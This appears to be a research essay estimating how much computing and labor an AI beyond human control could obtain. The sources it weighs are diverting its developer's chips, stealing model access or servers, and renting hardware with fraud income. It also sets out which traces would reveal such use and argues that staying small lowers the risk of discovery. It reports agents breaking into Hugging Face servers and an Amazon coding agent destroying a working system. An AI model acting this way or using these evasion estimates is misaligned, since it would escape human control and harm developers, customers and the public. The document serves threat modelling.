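For an AI that doesn't value its owner's profits, the opportunity cost matters mainly because it might expose the AI. At 2025 prices, diverting the labor of a thousand workers for a year would use $2 to $20 million of computing, at most 0.05% of Anthropic's annualized spending in late 2026. That could easily go unnoticed among ordinary waste. Diverting the labor of a million workers would use $2 to $20 billion, or 5 to 50% of the same spending. The true shares would be somewhat lower, since developers presumably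 charge more for tokens than the tokens cost to produce, but customers or managers would probably still notice so much missing work.

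## How much computing power an AI could use without paying

An AI that pays nothing for its computing is limited by how many chips it can use and for how long. The chips might belong to its developer, or to strangers whose computers or accounts it uses without permission. The AI might also copy its weights to outside hardware to avoid its developer's prices, but somebody would still have to rent, buy or steal the chips. These sources differ enormously in how much computing they could provide.

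### Inside the developer

The 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* was that OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run its models. One percent of that is 4,800 chips, which could run about 70,000 human-equivalent workers at the median rate, with a range from 4,000 to 3 million. At about 2 per chip, the same chips could run just under 10,000 agents handling long texts. For comparison, Epoch AI guessed that the leading AI companies together had on the order of 10,000 employees.

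Developers also use chips for research, and these can generally run models too. Research took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt gave a rougher breakdown for OpenAI in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a podcast: a quarter for outside customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. Either way, counting only the chips that serve customers leaves out half or more of OpenAI's computing power.

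The next table takes 1% of everything that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimates.

| Developer | 1% of capacity, in H100-equivalents | Workers at the median rate | Workers at the rate for long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17,400 | 250,000 | 35,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 15,800 | 230,000 | 32,000 |
| Anthropic | 11,900 | 170,000 | 24,000 |
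| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 10,000 | 145,000 | 20,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 6,200 | 90,000 | 12,000 |

A fixed percentage of a company's computing power also yields more labor every year as capacity grows. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI thought another year of similar growth was likely. That would give OpenAI almost 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and 1% of them could run about a million AI workers.

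One percent may be much too low or much too high. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that once AIs had automated most of an AI company's work, "huge fractions" of the company's computing power might go to things it did not want. Ten percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would have supported 2.5 million workers, far more than an escaped model could easily rent or steal. But Greenblatt was describing a company whose staff could no longer follow what was happening, and no company has reached that point.

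Today's companies run far fewer agents internally than their chips could support. Aditya Soni of Reuters reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If each copy does the work of 1.1 people, as Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 imply, those agents did the work of about 33,000 people. Running them would have taken about 2,300 H100-equivalents at the median rate, or 17,000 if they mostly handled long texts. That is between 0.2% and 1.4% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

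An AI could get far more labor by diverting chips than by diverting only the time of agents that already exist. One percent of Anthropic's chips could run 170,000 workers at the median rate, about five times the authorized workforce on that platform. One percent of the agents' time would provide the labor of only about 330 workers. An AI that could divert only the agents' time would have enough labor for the small attempts that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, but not for anything that needed a large organization.

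Anthropic says it screens every action on the platform before an agent carries it out. According to Soni, the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. This shows that an AI company can examine agents' work on this scale, at least automatically. The figures do not show how many of the blocked actions were harmful, or whether the screening missed any harmful ones.

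The gap between agents and chips could close. Greenblatt speculated that a company that had automated its research might spend a fifth of its computing power on running its AI workers, three-fifths on experiments and a fifth on training. A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would support about 5 million workers. Diverting 1% of their time would give an AI the equivalent of 51,000 workers without any extra chips.

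### Computing stolen from other people

An AI, or a person working with it, might steal access to a model or steal the use of computers. If they steal access, the developer runs the model as usual and bills a customer, so we can work out from the bill how much labor the thief obtained. At $10 per million tokens, the median worker's 2.7 million tokens a day cost $27.

| Stolen model access per day | Workers at $10 per million tokens | Workers at $50 per million tokens |
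|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 37 | 7 |
| $100,000 | 3,700 | 740 |
| $1 million | 37,000 | 7,400 |

Few victims use so much AI that they could lose a million dollars' worth a day without noticing. Meta's 85,000 employees are among the heaviest users known. AI writes about 1 million tokens a day for each of them, which in total equals the labor of roughly 31,000 workers. An AI that managed to steal a tenth as much would have the labor of 3,100 workers. To get a million workers, it would need to steal from more than 300 victims of that size. Any victim, or the developer that sold it access, could end that victim's part of the theft by closing an account.

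Most of the world's computers, if stolen, could not run a leading model at any useful speed. Kimi K2.6, for example, takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least seven chips, and in practice would use a standard server with eight. An expensive gaming card has perhaps 24 gigabytes, so one copy would need at least 21. A thousand hacked office computers might not have enough suitable memory for even one copy.

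The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran code on dozens of the company's servers. Suppose there were fifty servers with eight H100s each, which is probably a large overestimate. The agents could have run about 5,800 workers at the median rate, or 800 on long texts. Over the three days before Hugging Face detected the agents, even 5,800 workers would have done less than 70 worker-years of work. That might be enough for several more break-ins, but it's little compared with what the computers inside OpenAI, where those agents started, could do.

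### Copied weights on rented chips

If a model copied its weights to outside computers, it would no longer need its developer's permission or have to buy tokens, but it would still need chips. We can estimate their cost from OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, as its capacity grew from about 390,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If its capacity averaged one million over the year, each H100-equivalent cost about $16,000 for the year.

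At that price, chips for a thousand workers would cost about $1.1 million a year, and chips for a million workers about $1.1 billion. The same labor would cost $6.8 million and $6.8 billion at the token prices used for the previous section's median estimate. An escaped AI might therefore save five-sixths of the market price. It would probably save less, because OpenAI rents in bulk and has enough work to keep its chips busy. Chips have also become scarcer, and Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

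An AI would also have to rent enough computing power to run at least one copy. A server with eight H100s, at $16,000 a year each, would cost $128,000 a year. It could run about 120 workers at the median rate, but only about 15 on long texts. If the AI had too little work to keep the server busy, it would pay the same amount for less labor.

METR (2024) studied whether AI agents that had escaped human control could pay such bills. Its researchers had expected money and hardware to be serious obstacles, but concluded that neither was decisive and that the agents might grow to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people. For example, they calculated that agents with 5% of the market for one common type of business email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $200 million would rent 12,500 chips, enough for about 180,000 workers at the median rate or 25,000 working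 on long texts.

This calculation assumes that the agents could take that share from human criminals, and that the people they defrauded and the police would let them keep it. Income from crime would also attract attention for reasons unrelated to computing. But a hundredth of that income, two million dollars a year, would still rent the chips for a fairly large workforce of 1,800.

An escaped model's advantage over other AI might not last long. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a public model. If the escaped model could not improve itself, within about four months defenders everywhere would have models of similar ability and could run them on far more chips.

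### Whether there are enough suitable chips outside the companies

The five leading developers in the table probably had access to less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, when roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were operating, according to Epoch AI. Other companies, universities and governments used the rest for smaller language models, video recommendations, image generation and many other tasks.

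Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has debated critics about whether a superintelligent AI could run on such hardware. One critic thought it could not yet. A very large model has to be split across many chips that constantly exchange data, and he doubted that chips outside the AI companies had fast enough connections. He therefore thought an AI's only realistic way to gain power was to use its developer's computers without authorization.

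Byrnes replied that these requirements are much stricter for training a model than for running it. He also expects future AI to use computing far more efficiently than today's language models, and has suggested that a superintelligence might need at most about one chip to match one person, even while it kept learning. Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 is higher, at 15 workers per chip, but it covers only tasks GPT-5 can do, whereas Byrnes's AI could learn anything a person could. At one worker per chip, the chips that the leading developers don't use could still run at least 8 million workers.

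The critic agreed that AI would become more efficient, but thought the first version of any new kind of AI would be wasteful. He argued that the outcome would already have been decided inside the companies, for better or worse, by the time a superintelligence could run on ordinary personal computers. This is a good reason not to base an estimate for the next few years on the most efficient AI that is physically possible, but it doesn't show that the first dangerous AI will need a company's data centers.

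A rough calculation from another online discussion suggests that slow connections between servers would reduce the amount of labor but not eliminate it. The calculation assumes a model with ten trillion weights, ten times as many as Kimi K2.6, spread over 20 servers with eight H100s each. With an ordinary data-center network between the servers, the model might write around 15,000 tokens a second, which equals the output of about 480 workers. That is 3 workers for each of the 160 chips, a fifth of Epoch AI's median rate. The participant who made the calculation called the network speed borderline and noted that output could be much lower with other models or worse connections.

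Byrnes and his critic also disagreed about what would happen to outside hardware if human industry collapsed. Byrnes imagined an AI as clever as John von Neumann that survived everyone's death on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots. He argued it could collect abandoned chips and panels, running another copy of itself on each chip. Chips can last for decades, so it would have plenty of time to rebuild industry. The critic answered that power grids would fail within days, and that an AI with so little computing power could not replace human industry for a very long time.

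Byrnes and the critic seem to have been answering different questions. Byrnes's AI survives because it starts tiny and can wait, while the critic had in mind one that needed large data centers. It therefore matters how much electricity each copy needs. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents come to about 1.1 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. An eight-chip server running one copy of one of today's largest public models would use nearly 9 kilowatts around the clock, which would take a small field of solar panels and a lot of batteries. Byrnes's example is much more plausible if his expectations about efficiency are right. Either way, it concerns a world without people, and an AI that still faced human opponents could not count on having decades to wait.

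### Hard to eliminate, but short of 5%

Some researchers take the middle position that AIs of roughly human ability might be very hard to eliminate once they were running outside anyone's control, because AI chips are spread over many countries with different laws. One defender of this position said he was not predicting that such AIs would obtain 5% of the world's chips. He thought governments and companies could keep them away from most of the supply, and that the AIs' share would shrink as manufacturers and buyers handled new chips more carefully. He also thought the AIs would need much greater abilities, or many more resources, to take over.

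Data on chip ownership support him. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. If those five companies refused to serve such AIs, 5% of the world total would be about a sixth of the remainder, most of which paying customers already use.

Still, 5% of the chips operating at the end of 2025 was 800,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 12 million workers at the median rate. Even 0.1% would have supported 230,000. An AI could thus use a negligible share of the computing market and still have more workers than most large companies. The argument that escaped AIs would never hold 5% rules out the hundreds of millions of copies that Karnofsky discusses, but it does little to rule out an attempt that needed thousands or even hundreds of thousands of workers.

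A skeptic in the same discussion replied that more labor would make such AIs easier to detect and shut down, and that it would be fairly easy to stop them from paying for computing even if it was hard to stop them from making money. Others doubted that the payments would be easy to stop, since so many businesses rent out AI chips. They did not settle the point, but both sides accepted that operating at a larger scale has drawbacks for the AIs.

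### How larger use becomes more visible

If an AI diverted chips inside its developer, the most obvious sign would be missing output. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so the diverted chips would usually have been in use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models wrote 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. At $10 per million tokens, one percent of that would sell for about $1.9 million. A company might overlook that loss for a while, but probably not the loss of a tenth of its output, or $19 million a day. Chips used for experiments don't serve customers, but researchers compete for them and would notice if their work took longer.

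An AI running outside would need someone to supply its electricity. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would power roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI. By the same conversion, the 70 chips that a thousand workers need would use as much electricity as 60 homes, which no power company would find unusual. A million workers would use as much as 59,000 homes, and 5% of the world's chips would use as much as 690,000. Chips that an AI diverted or stole would already be drawing power, so electricity use would reveal new data centers much better than the misuse of existing ones.

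Large operations also leave records. To study how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in intelligence, cybersecurity and AI safety. Their paper, *Signals in the Noise*, describes 12 kinds of observable traces, including network traffic, purchasing records and conversations that users have published. They consider traffic to the companies that run leading models the most reliable structural sign, because only a few cloud providers handle most of it. Unusual bills and purchases of computing could also be evidence.

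Bollinger and colleagues do not claim that this would be enough. People cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone, and nobody has tested the paper's methods on a confirmed case. Cloud providers hold many of the most useful records, but other organizations currently watch for dangerous AI behavior. Outsiders can also see less when a model runs on its owner's hardware than in the cloud.

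They expect AI that an institution has legitimately deployed to cause trouble sooner than AI that has escaped. In one of their examples, from December 2025, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a working system, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent can do this without any extra computing power, so nobody could anticipate it by counting chips. They add that people tend to check agents' work less carefully as the agents prove useful.

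A simple model shows how the risk of discovery could limit the total amount of work. Suppose that every thousand chips an AI uses without permission adds a 1% chance of discovery each month, and that discovery ends the attempt. The AI would last about 100 months on average with a thousand chips, and about 10 months with ten thousand. Either way, it would get about 8,300 chip-years on average, or 120,000 worker-years at the median rate. A larger workforce would finish a given project sooner but would not, on average, get more done.

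The 1% figure is invented, and the risk might not grow in proportion to the operation's size. If people investigate only when losses pass some threshold, a small operation could continue almost indefinitely while a large one ended quickly, so the AI would get the most total labor by staying small. If the AI's developer could not tell legitimate work from unauthorized work, extra chips would add hardly any risk. The amount of labor an AI could get may therefore depend as much on how well developers track the use of their chips as on how many chips they own.

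### How much labor each source could supply

The following table compares the main cases, using chip numbers from the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Workers at the median rate | Workers at the rate for long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty stolen eight-chip servers | 400 | 5,800 | 800 |
| Chips rented for $200 million a year | 12,500 | 180,000 | 25,000 |
| 1% of OpenAI's capacity | 17,400 | 250,000 | 35,000 |
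| 10% of OpenAI's capacity | 174,000 | 2.5 million | 350,000 |
| 5% of the chips operating worldwide | 800,000 | 12 million | 1.6 million |

Any of these sources could run a hundred or a thousand workers, even if the AI stole only a few servers. A persuasion campaign that took 350 worker-years would need about 4,200 workers to finish in a month. That is near the limit of what fifty stolen servers could run, but a small part of what an AI could run by diverting a modest amount of a developer's computing power.

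An AI could not steal nearly enough computing power to run the 400,000 AI workers that might direct the world's governments and large companies. Renting chips for them would cost over $400 million a year at the median rate. Running them inside OpenAI would take 1.6% of the company's computing capacity, or about 12% if the work involved long texts. A million workers would need about 69,000 H100-equivalents, which is 4% of OpenAI's capacity or 0.4% of the chips operating worldwide. They would need about seven times as many if the work involved long texts.

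Reading and analyzing everything people say would take about 6.5 million AI workers running on 450,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of OpenAI's capacity. Any company would notice losing that much. The 950 million workers in Karnofsky's argument would need four times as many chips as were operating worldwide.

However, the largest of these estimates are mostly about holding control, and an AI would need unpaid computing only until it seized control. After that, it could use the world's data centers openly. But if the first AI able to attempt a takeover needed 100 times as much computing per task as GPT-5, 1% of OpenAI's chips would run only about 2,500 workers, and fifty stolen servers would run fewer than 60.
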